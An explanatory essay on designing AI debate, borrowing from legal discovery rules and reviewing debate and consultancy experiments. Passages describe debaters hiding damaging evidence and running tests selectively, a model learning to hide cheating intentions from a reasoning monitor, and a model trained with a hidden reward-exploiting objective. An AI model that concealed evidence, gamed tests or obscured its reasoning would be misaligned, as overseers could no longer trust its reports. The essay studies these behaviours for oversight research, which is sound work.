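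Excluding undisclosed evidence stops a party from saving a helpful document for a surprise at trial, but not from hiding a harmful one, because the party never wanted to use it. Preventing that requires one of the heavier penalties and a way to find out that the document exists.

### Duties to disclose harmful evidence

A system of requests works poorly when the opponent does not know what to ask for or the other side answers incompletely. In Maryland, Brady and a companion, Boblit, stood trial separately for a murder committed during a robbery. Brady admitted taking part but testified that Boblit killed the victim. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after his conviction, death sentence and first appeal.

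In *Brady v. Maryland* (Douglas, 1963), the US Supreme Court held that the prosecution violates due process when it withholds favourable evidence that the accused has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment. The rule applies "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution", because its purpose is to avoid an unfair trial, not to punish the prosecutor. A test based on the effect of withholding evidence suits AI oversight, because it may be impossible to establish what a model intended.

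The *Brady* duty applies only to the prosecution. A similar one-way duty could suit a debate in which one side holds most of the evidence, such as when a proposer defends work that a critic must examine from outside. But the side with the evidence decides for itself what is material and favourable to its opponent, and the opponent can challenge only the omissions it discovers.

In the English business courts, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD* requires each party to disclose its "known adverse documents", even if nobody asks for them and the court makes no order. A document is adverse if it contradicts or materially damages the party's own version of a disputed issue, or supports the opponent's. A document is known if the party is aware of it without any further search. A company counts as aware if anyone responsible for the events or for the litigation is aware, and it must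 take reasonable steps to check with anyone who had such responsibility but has since left.

According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Mr Justice Smith ruled that this checking usually requires a company to ask both senior managers and the people who dealt with the events about the precise issues in the case. Asking people what they know is different from searching the files, so a party that has never searched them may have nothing to disclose.

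The court can fill this gap by ordering a search. The Ministry of Justice sets out five levels of disclosure, which the court can apply separately to each issue:

- **Model A:** known adverse documents only.
- **Model B:** also the key documents behind each side's case.
- **Model C:** a search for particular documents or narrow classes of document.
- **Model D:** a search for documents likely to help or harm either side.
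- **Model E:** a wider search that includes documents which might merely lead to others, for exceptional cases.

Other provisions make it harder to overwhelm an opponent with documents. Parties must make reasonable efforts not to send irrelevant documents, and should generally supply electronic files in a form that the recipient can search as easily as the sender can. Anyone who signs a false disclosure certificate without honestly believing it to be true may face proceedings for contempt of court.

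### Why preparation gets more protection than facts

In 1943 a tug sank in the Delaware River and five of its nine crew drowned. The owners' lawyer, Fortenbaugh, interviewed the survivors to prepare for lawsuits. A claimant then demanded copies of their written statements and an account of what other witnesses had told Fortenbaugh. Murphy (1947) explained in *Hickman v. Taylor* why the US Supreme Court refused the demand.

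The claimant was entitled to the facts, because the Court considered "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts gathered by both parties" essential to litigation. But the survivors had already testified at a public hearing, the owners had answered detailed questions, and the claimant's lawyer could interview the witnesses. Lawyers also needed some privacy to sort the evidence and plan a case. Murphy wrote that "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten" if opponents could read lawyers' files on demand.

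Rule 26 now contains a similar protection. A party can obtain material that the other side prepared for trial only by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyer's mental impressions, opinions and legal theories.

Experience with expert witnesses supports Murphy's prediction. Lawyers could once obtain drafts of an opposing expert's report, which in theory could help a jury see how much the opposing lawyer had shaped the expert's opinion. Gallagher & Kennedy's *Expert Discovery Questions Remain* quotes the rules committee's finding that lawyers and experts would "take elaborate steps to avoid creating any discoverable record". Some lawyers told their experts to take no notes and write no drafts, while others avoided almost all collaboration with their experts.

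The present rule protects drafts and most communications between lawyers and experts from discovery. The final report must still give every opinion the expert will express, the reasons for it and the facts or data the expert considered. The opponent can also find out which facts and assumptions came from the lawyer.

### What the opponent sees and what the jury sees

A party may obtain a document that the jury never sees, because under Rule 26 information need not be admissible as evidence to be discoverable. Separate rules govern what the jury may consider. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues, creating unfair prejudice or wasting time.

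One side may have to disclose evidence to the other even if that evidence is not admissible at trial. Suppose an employee of the brake company sent an email repeating a rumour about failed tests. A jury might give the rumour too much weight, but the driver's lawyer could use the email to find the engineer who ran the tests. In *Brady*, the prosecution should have given Brady the confession, but the Supreme Court understood Maryland's appeal court to have ruled that it was not admissible on the question of guilt. Brady therefore received a new trial only on punishment.

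Debates over a hidden text already separate what the opponent can read from what the judge can read in a similar way. A person or another model could also screen out misleading arguments before they reach the judge. The screener would need to recognise misleading arguments, which may be exactly what the judge finds difficult. The judge should not be the screener, because a judge cannot easily disregard an argument after reading it.

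### What economic models of discovery show

Economists who model discovery mostly study whether the parties settle before trial, on what terms and at what cost. They say much less about whether verdicts are correct.

*Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (Shavell, 1989) considers a plaintiff who knows more than the defendant about what a court would award. The plaintiff can reveal this information free of charge, and the defendant then makes a single offer. Plaintiffs who expect an award above a certain threshold reveal their evidence and settle for more than they would have got by staying silent. The others stay silent and also settle, because the defendant may offer silent plaintiffs enough that even the strongest of them would gain nothing by disclosing.

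*An Analysis of Discovery Rules* (Sobel, 1989) models a lawsuit in which both sides have private information. The plaintiff knows how serious her injury is, and the defendant knows how negligent he was. The defendant makes an offer. If the plaintiff rejects it, she makes a demand, and if the defendant refuses that, they go to trial. Under mandatory discovery, a defendant whose offer is rejected must reveal his information, at some cost, before the plaintiff makes her demand.

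In Sobel's model, defendants never disclose voluntarily if disclosure costs anything. The plaintiff makes the last demand, so she captures whatever the two sides save by avoiding a trial. Even if she treats silence as a sign of a weak case, a defendant with a strong case can refuse her demand and do as well in court as he would by disclosing. This is an important exception to the unravelling argument, which assumes that disclosure is free.

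In Sobel's model, mandatory discovery makes trials less likely, benefits plaintiffs and harms defendants. Suppose half of all plaintiffs have serious injuries, 60% of defendants have weak cases, and a serious injury and a weak defence each raise the award by the total cost of a trial. In the simplest version of the model, with a single demand and no earlier offer, disclosure reduces the share of cases that go to trial from 55% to 25%. Without disclosure, the plaintiff does not know how strong the defence is and gambles on a high demand, which every defendant with a strong case rejects.

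*Civil Litigation with Mandatory Discovery and Voluntary Transmission of Private Information* (Farmer and Pecorino, 2005) shows that the effect of discovery depends on who makes the final offer. If the uninformed party makes it, that party uses discovery when it is cheap enough, but the informed party discloses nothing voluntarily. If the informed party makes the final offer, nobody uses discovery, but the informed party volunteers its information when the cost of doing so is low.

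Earlier models generally found that discovery harms the party with private information. Bernhardt and Xu (2014), in *The Optimal Extent of Discovery*, reach the opposite conclusion by letting that party choose when to make an offer. The defendant in their model knows its chance of winning at trial and can make offers before and after discovery. Discovery has some chance of exposing what the defendant knows, and raising that chance costs more. Defendants with weak cases try to settle early, while those with strong cases wait, so the timing of an offer reveals something about the strength of the case.

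Limited discovery minimises the expected cost of litigation in this model, and in the basic version the defendant receives the whole saving. Exhaustive discovery saves nothing, because it amounts to holding the trial early. The best amount of discovery is greater when more defendants have strong cases.

Debaters do not settle, so most of these results do not apply to debate. The models also cannot show that discovery improves accuracy. Sobel assumes that the court learns both sides' private information at trial, so discovery cannot change the verdict in that model.

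Bernhardt and Xu explain why an innocent party may be unable to clear itself. A defendant with no damaging documents cannot prove it by handing over harmless ones, because a guilty defendant could do the same. If the plaintiff chooses which files to inspect, finding nothing damaging is stronger evidence of innocence. The operator of an AI debate could let each side inspect a sample of its opponent's files when sharing everything would cost too much. If 5 out of 100 files are damaging, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them 68% of the time. If only one is damaging, the chance falls to 20%.

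### Evidence on accuracy and cost

Few studies measure what discovery does in practice. The US rules committee asked Columbia Law School's Project for Effective Justice to survey its use, according to the committee's notes in govinfo (2011). The notes to Justia's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* report that discovery often produced evidence the parties could not otherwise have obtained. The survey found no positive evidence that discovery promotes settlement, the effect that economists' models emphasise. More evidence should help a court decide correctly, but a survey of real cases cannot confirm this because there is no independent record of the right verdicts.

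Experimenters can get around this by inventing the case. In 1973, Lind, Thibaut and Walker had participants act as lawyers who bought facts about a dispute and chose which to present. When the early facts went against a client, that client's lawyers searched harder than investigators working for the court. This made the case look more balanced than the full facts warranted. The experiment shows that opposing sides can distort the evidence by how hard they search, but it did not compare rules on sharing.

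Between 2017 and 2020, federal courts in Arizona and northern Illinois tried a rule much closer to automatic sharing. Parties had to disclose relevant information at the start of a case whether it helped or harmed them. The evaluation of this pilot focused on case length and lawyers' opinions of the rule, so it provides little evidence about accuracy.

### Enforcing disclosure between AI debaters

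A court relies on each party to search its own files, so it needs certificates and penalties. The operator of an AI debate can often do without them. If every search, download and program run goes through the operator's software, the software can copy the results to the opponent automatically. The debater does not have to decide what is relevant or harmful, and cannot leave anything out.

This is not always possible, because two debaters may run on different companies' computers, or one may have received private files before the debate. The operator then needs penalties, which may have to be severe.

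Suppose a debater has a document proving its own answer wrong. If it discloses the document, it loses. If it hides the document, the judge has to guess and the debater wins half the time. A rule that it forfeits the debate if the operator discovers the document won't deter it, because it would also lose by disclosing. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the debater does better by disclosing only if the penalty on top of the forfeit is worth more than 4.5 wins (0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1). Awarding the penalty to the opponent would keep the game zero-sum, but it would also give each side a reason to make false accusations.

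The case for sharing depends on the type of material. The table compares five types by their nearest legal equivalent, whether the operator can check that disclosure is complete, and how sharing might change the debater's behaviour.

| Material | Nearest legal equivalent | Can the operator check compliance? | Likely effect on the debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sources | Relevant documents, including adverse ones | Yes, if all retrieval goes through its software | May search less; little effect on what it writes |
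| Tool logs | Test results and the data behind an expert's opinion | Yes, if all tools run on its systems | May run fewer tests |
| Discarded drafts | Protected drafts and trial preparation | Yes for written drafts, but not for ideas the model never wrote down | May write fewer or less candid drafts |
| Reasoning traces | A lawyer's mental impressions | It can check that the text is complete, but not that it reflects the real reasoning | In training, may stop writing down anything damaging |
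| Model internals | A medical or psychological examination | It can supply a complete copy, but experts may disagree about what it means | No direct effect on text, unless training also rewards or penalises the findings |

### Sources and tool logs

Retrieved sources are the easiest material to justify sharing, because they contain the evidence an honest debater needs to refute a lie, and the operator can usually copy them automatically.

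One objection is that a debater could bury the important file among irrelevant ones. The operator could borrow remedies from the English rules, such as giving both sides equally good search tools and discouraging irrelevant material. It could also penalise a debater for each file it opens. For a minor question, reading everything may take more effort than a correct answer justifies, and the proportionality factors in Rule 26 would favour sharing only the documents that a debater cites, with the rest available on request.

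Another objection is that a debater may put less effort into research if its opponent gets the results. In the earlier example, where each side had a 60% chance of holding the decisive document, sharing still reduces errors unless the drop in effort lowers that chance below about 37%. Rewarding a debater when either side uses a document that debater found would help maintain the incentive to search, but the reward would have to come from outside the zero-sum contest.

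Tool logs record the programs a debater ran, the inputs it chose and the results, so they expose selective testing. If a wrong answer passes an unreliable test 5% of the time, a debater that runs 20 independent versions of the test has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to show the judge. With the log, the opponent can point out the 19 or so failures and rerun the code with different inputs.

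Under US civil procedure, a party can consult an expert in preparation for trial and, if it dislikes the result, not call that expert as a witness. The opponent can then obtain the expert's findings only in exceptional circumstances, for instance if it has no practical way to investigate the same subject. This protection lets a party explore its case without creating evidence for the other side. AI debates have less need for it, because tests often take few resources and the operator can reward careful investigation directly. But if a debater always loses after a failed test, it may learn to run only tests that it expects to pass.

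### Drafts and reasoning traces

A debater's discarded drafts can be useful to its opponent. The debater may have written a convincing case for the other answer before the operator told it which side to defend, or it may have dropped an argument after finding a counterexample. Some systems write several versions of a speech and submit the one that a scoring model predicts will be most persuasive. An opponent who sees all the versions can tell which claims stayed the same and which the debater changed to suit the judge.

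But most drafts contain ordinary mistakes, and an opponent could use a corrected mistake to make a sound argument look unreliable. The rule for experts offers a sensible compromise, in which a debater would keep the wording of its drafts private but disclose any facts, test results or counterexamples it found while writing them. If the operator already shares all sources and tool logs, the drafts probably add few useful facts. The main exception is a flaw that the debater found by reasoning alone.

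The same choice matters more for reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A trace may state outright that the assigned answer is wrong or that a quotation is out of context, which would show the opponent where to look for proof. Courts give a lawyer's thoughts their strongest protection, and although some of their reasons, such as the morale of the legal profession, do not apply to a model, the concern that disclosure could discourage writing things down does.

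Showing a debater's reasoning trace to its opponent during training creates a serious risk that the debater will learn to hide admissions, even if the judge never reads the trace. If the opponent uses an admission to win, the debater receives a lower reward. Over many debates, training will favour traces without admissions, whether the debater has become more honest or only less open. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar effect in a model that was penalised during training when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped stating the intention.

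So a developer that wants to use traces to monitor a model has a good reason to keep them from the opponent during training, as Kenton and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments. The reason is weaker when a debate settles a single question and doesn't affect later training, because sharing the trace could then expose a lie without teaching the model to hide the next one. The opponent should still treat the trace as a lead to follow up, because it may omit the considerations that determined the answer.

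### Model internals

A model's internals include its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text). Even if an opponent can detect a debater's lie from the debater's activations, as Irving and colleagues expected, a judge who cannot interpret activations has to trust the opponent's reading of them. The opponent would still need evidence that the judge can check, such as a quotation or a calculation.

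*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known test of how much it helps to have a model's weights and training data, though the participants were auditors rather than debaters. The researchers trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the reward models that score an AI system's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

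The methods that worked included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour and examining its internal computations with interpretability tools. The result suggests that deeper access can matter a great deal, but four teams are too few to estimate how much. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the comparison does not show what they would have achieved with weights alone. The data was an unusually direct source of clues because the researchers had created the objective partly by training the model on documents that described the errors. The teams also had days to investigate, whereas a debater may have only a few minutes.

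Developers also have commercial and security reasons not to give their model's weights to a competitor's system. Courts face similar conflicts and sometimes resolve them without giving the material to the opposing party. Rule 26, as published by the University of Iowa, lets a court order that a trade secret be revealed only in a specified way. Rule 35 lets a court order a party to undergo a physical or mental examination by a qualified examiner if the party's condition is in dispute and there is good cause. The examiner's written report must include the findings and any test results.

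An AI debate could use an independent examiner in the same way. The examiner would inspect the weights and training data before the debates begin, and look at activations from a particular debate if one side gave a good reason. Both debaters would receive the findings but not the model itself. The examiner would also have more time than a debater to check whether an apparent sign of deception was real.

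## Deciding how much of the source the judge reads

Once both sides have the same material, the designer must decide how much of it the judge reads. Reading everything would let the judge check every claim, but the judge may not have time. The alternative is to let the debaters pick out the passages that matter. Most of the evidence about this choice comes from experiments in which people or AI models argue about a short story that the judge has not read.

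### The hidden-text experiment

Experimenters usually take the story from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four possible answers, but experimenters keep only the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. They also prefer questions that require careful reading, typically ones that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

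The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and quotes from the source. Because the experimenters know the right answer, they can count how often the judge chooses it. Fiction works well as the source because the judge is unlikely to know the facts from elsewhere. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

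### Judges who could skim the story

The earliest of these experiments gave judges some access to the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

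The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds for each question. They saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotes, or the story with the quotes and the arguments. Clicking on a quote took them to its place in the story. Three people judged each question in each condition, and the published arguments cover 1,472 questions, which implies about 13,000 judgments.

The quotes made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with quotes, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with quotes and arguments, depending partly on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the quotes had been more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference, and nearly a quarter of the judges said they distrusted the arguments and ignored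 them.

One possible reason was that neither writer could answer the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Its judges, the best 16 of an initial 32, had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first round of arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments.

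Judges could also abstain. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining, judges who had seen all the material were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

### Hiding the story altogether

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read any of the story. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, who included 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as judges, debaters and consultants. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judge was always a person.

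| Who argued | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in a debate | 154 | 84% |
| One person as consultant | 96 | 74% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 in a debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% |

Judges of human debates did well after seeing, on average, only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that perfect judging would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions are ambiguous or have a mistaken official answer. The advantage of human debate over human consultancy was only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect, because the researchers introduced consultancy several months into the experiment and the participants changed over time.

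With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one as a consultant, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. It also quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained a clearer result with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech and submitted the one that a model imitating the judge rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, with each full transcript limited to 900 words. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments about 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were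 right 60% of the time. An AI judge was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time under the same three conditions.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, for example by changing how many versions of an argument they wrote. Making debaters more persuasive raised the AI judge's accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

Those debaters had instructions to win but no training in how to do it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win two-round debates. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to imitate human judges. On 433 test questions, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded them for making the judge accurate. Averaged over the stages of training,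 accuracy was 77% with debate. The researchers compared this with three forms of consultancy:

- **One consultant:** 68%.
- **Two consultants arguing for opposite answers, whom the judge scores separately:** 72%.
- **Two consultants arguing for opposite answers, whom the judge reads side by side:** 75%.

The two consultants never see each other's speeches, so they cannot refute each other, but a judge who read both speeches side by side was almost as accurate as one who read a debate. One-round debates, which also leave no chance for refutation, were as accurate as two-round ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the best case for each answer. This is some evidence against the original idea that debate works because honest debaters expose lies. But the debaters were very weak by current standards, and stronger ones may be better at refutation.

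Training also led debaters to quote 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first.

### Why the later experiments found a benefit

According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael's team attributed the difference from the 2022 results to three changes: the judge could no longer read the story, the debates could last longer, and the judge could ask questions.

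The later experiments give little support to the explanations based on debate length and judges' questions. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and that AI judges did best after only one or two rounds. Access to the story is therefore the most plausible of the three explanations. In 2022, judges could search the story themselves and were right about two-thirds of the time without any help, so the debaters had less to add.

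A change in the comparison probably matters as much. In the 2022 experiments, judges who saw no arguments still had quotes from both sides, so the experiments tested whether arguments add anything to those quotes. The later experiments compared debate with a lone consultant, which is much easier to beat.

Khan and colleagues also ran a test similar to the 2022 comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and both debaters. The debaters could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The same pattern appeared in consultancy.

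The experiments from 2022 and 2024 are compatible. Judges benefit from passages that two opposing sides select, but there is little evidence that they also benefit from the accompanying arguments. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments, because arguments make a debate easier for people to read and real debates are likely to include them.

### What a verified quote proves

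Quotes help a judge who cannot see the story only if they are genuine. In the system Khan and colleagues used, debaters marked each quote, and software labeled it as verified if it exactly matched part of the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

The labels work only if the judge pays attention to them. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge at first trusted unverified quotes as much as verified ones. They rewrote its instructions and tested it on debates with altered labels. Its accuracy was high when they marked the dishonest debater's quotes as unverified and low when they did the same to the honest debater's. Designers who use an AI judge should run this kind of test before relying on the labels.

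Exact matching still allows distortion. A debater could quote "the captain was guilty" from the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain was guilty" and receive a verified label. Because the software ignores punctuation, it would also accept "He took the money." when the story has "He took the money?" And a quote may be complete and accurate but come from a character who is lying or mistaken.

The two sides can disagree about what a quote shows even when nobody has cut or altered it. In an example from Parrish and colleagues, the question is what an alien ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. To support the wrong answer, the dishonest writer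 added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

The honest side's best reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quote can prove that something is missing from a text, but a judge could check this in seconds by searching the story for "bounty". A search box would therefore be a useful addition to verified quotes, even when the judge has no time to read the source.

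The usual answer to a misleading quote is for the opponent to supply the missing context. This uses up some of the opponent's limited space, and it fails if the opponent doesn't notice the problem. Software could instead show the judge the sentences before and after every quote. Judges in the 2022 experiments could do something similar by clicking on a quote to see it in the story.

### Limits on quotation

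These experiments provide little direct evidence about how long quotes should be. In a pilot study with human judges, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92% across all their pilots and the main test, so length made no large difference. But they varied the total length of the arguments, not the share that debaters could use for quotes.

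Giving both sides the same limit has better evidence behind it. In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that each additional quote made judges more likely to choose the answer it supported, by 4.2 percentage points when judges also saw arguments and 2.8 points when they saw only quotes. A side with more space could therefore gain an advantage by quoting more often, whether or not its answer was right.

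### What a lone consultant leaves out

A consultant can mislead a judge using only verified quotes, by choosing passages that fit the wrong answer and leaving out the one that disproves it. The judge can ask for evidence against the consultant's answer, but an honest consultant may have none and a dishonest one can pretend to have none, as managers can in Dye's model.

Judges in consultancy erred most often because the consultant left out key evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same in 74% of theirs. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the missing passage, but often did not.

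An opponent who has read the story can supply that passage. In Michael and colleagues' human sessions, dishonest consultants misled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters, who faced an opponent, did so only 16% of the time. Having an opponent thus cut successful deception by more than half. This reduction covers every kind of deception, and neither study directly measured how often an opponent revealed something that a lone consultant would have hidden.

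Researchers in both experiments analysed the judges' wrong decisions, which allows a rough estimate of how often missing evidence contributed. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and failure to extract key evidence contributed to 74% of those errors, or about 16% of all consultancies. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and the honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to 67% of those errors, or about 8% of all debates. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues gives about 14% of consultancies and 7% of debates. In both experiments, an opponent roughly halved the share of decisions that went wrong because the judge did not see the right evidence. However, the two categories of error are not exactly equivalent, and the analysis by Michael and colleagues covers only about 25 wrong decisions of each type.

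The remaining errors show that an opponent with access to the right passage may still fail to find it. In both studies, when the judge chose the wrong answer in a debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater had overlooked strong evidence or, if it was an AI, repeated quotes it had already used. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as debaters become more capable, and omission by lone consultants to become a bigger problem.

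### Judges who already have an opinion

QuALITY judges start with no opinion about the answer, which is unusual outside a laboratory. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with strong prior beliefs. They asked 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, whether claims about the disease were true or false. Experts had checked the 121 claims against scientific articles.

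GPT-4o received relevant sources and cited them in its arguments. It argued both sides in 448 debates and one side in 448 consultancies. Sessions had three rounds and took about 11 minutes on average. Judges could ask questions during the rounds and gave an answer before and after each session.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
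| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. Among sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

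The main danger of consultancy was that consultants could persuade judges to abandon correct answers. When a consultant wrongly contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Among judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer, about 36% switched to the wrong one after a consultancy, compared with 13% after a debate.

Rahman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge, giving it personas that matched the human participants. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% if they did not. Telling the debaters about the judge's beliefs made little difference to accuracy, at least with debaters that had not trained against that judge.

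The experiment extends the argument for including a second side to cases with real sources and judges who hold opinions. It did not vary how much of the sources the judges could read, so it cannot show whether they would have done better with access to the scientific articles themselves.

### Choosing what to show the judge

The table compares the main options for a 5,000-word story. Reading times assume 250 words a minute. The debate time is an average based on Khan and colleagues, whose human judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments of debates and consultancies. The results come from different questions and judges, so small differences between rows mean little.

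| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|
| The whole story | People: at least 89%; AI judge: 92.5% | About 20 minutes |
| A quick look at the story, plus quotes from both sides | People: 72% to 74% | Up to 90 seconds, plus reading the question |
| Arguments and verified quotes | People: 84% to 88%; AI judge: 76% | At least 9 minutes |
| Verified quotes from both sides only | AI judge: higher than with arguments and quotes | Probably less than for a full debate |
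| Arguments only | AI judge: lower than with arguments and quotes | Probably similar to a full debate |

A judge who can read the whole source should normally have it. This applies especially to AI judges, which can read a short story in seconds and are much less accurate without it. Experimenters hide the story only to create an information gap, and a designer settling a real question has no reason to do the same.

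When the judge is a person and the source is short, debate cuts reading time by about half and perhaps lowers accuracy by a few percentage points. It saves much more time on long sources, because the designer can keep the debate short, while reading 100,000 words at the same speed would take nearly seven hours. But a longer source gives a dishonest debater more misleading passages to choose from and makes it harder for the honest one to find the best reply. Khan and colleagues consider it an open question whether their results would hold with much more evidence.

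If the source is too long for the judge to read, the evidence supports showing verified quotes from both sides rather than arguments alone. The designer can reduce the risk of misleading quotes by showing the surrounding sentences and letting the judge search the source. For an AI judge, it is also worth testing whether quotes work better without arguments. People may need some explanation to see why a quote matters, and none of these experiments gave them only quotes, without the arguments or the story.

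The judge could also start with the debate and read more of the source only when unsure. In the debates without questions that Khan and colleagues ran, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their decisions, and 94% of those decisions were right. Only the other 35% would need further reading. This depends on judges knowing when they are likely to be wrong, and they do not always know. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues studied, decisions made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. The designer should therefore check a random sample of the confident decisions against the full source.

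Showing the judge only the arguments is a last resort, for questions with no source the judge could check. Having two sides still helps, because the judge hears the case for each answer. But when the sides disagree about a fact, the judge has only their word to go on.

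## Deciding whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge

If debate helps mainly because the debaters quote a text the judge cannot read, it will do little for people who can read a whole program or proof but still cannot tell whether it is right.

### Nine tasks, six with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks of 128 questions each, with two possible answers per question. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not read: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a graduate-level science question. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Five covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanation. The sixth used college-level questions with images.

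In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all much weaker than current models. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone.

| Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge (3 tasks) | Better | Better, except with Gemma 7B; worse than letting the judge read the text |
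| Text only, nothing hidden (5 tasks) | Better | Worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro; better with GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037); no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro (*p* = 0.1) |
| Text and images, nothing hidden (1 task) | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.11) |

The unaided judge is a more useful comparison than consultancy, because consultancy is easy to beat and a designer can always leave the debaters out. Compared with the unaided judge, debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked the text. GPT-3.5 was the only judge that improved when nothing was hidden, and one such result among several comparisons is weak evidence.

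More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate when a text was hidden from the judge, but when nothing was hidden, it made little difference which model was debating.

To see why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which the strongest judge chose wrongly although it could see everything. Twelve came from the logic task, and in 11 of these the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 concerned common misconceptions, and the judge usually erred because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. More evidence would not have helped in the logic debates, because the judge already had the premises and the objection but failed to reason correctly from them.

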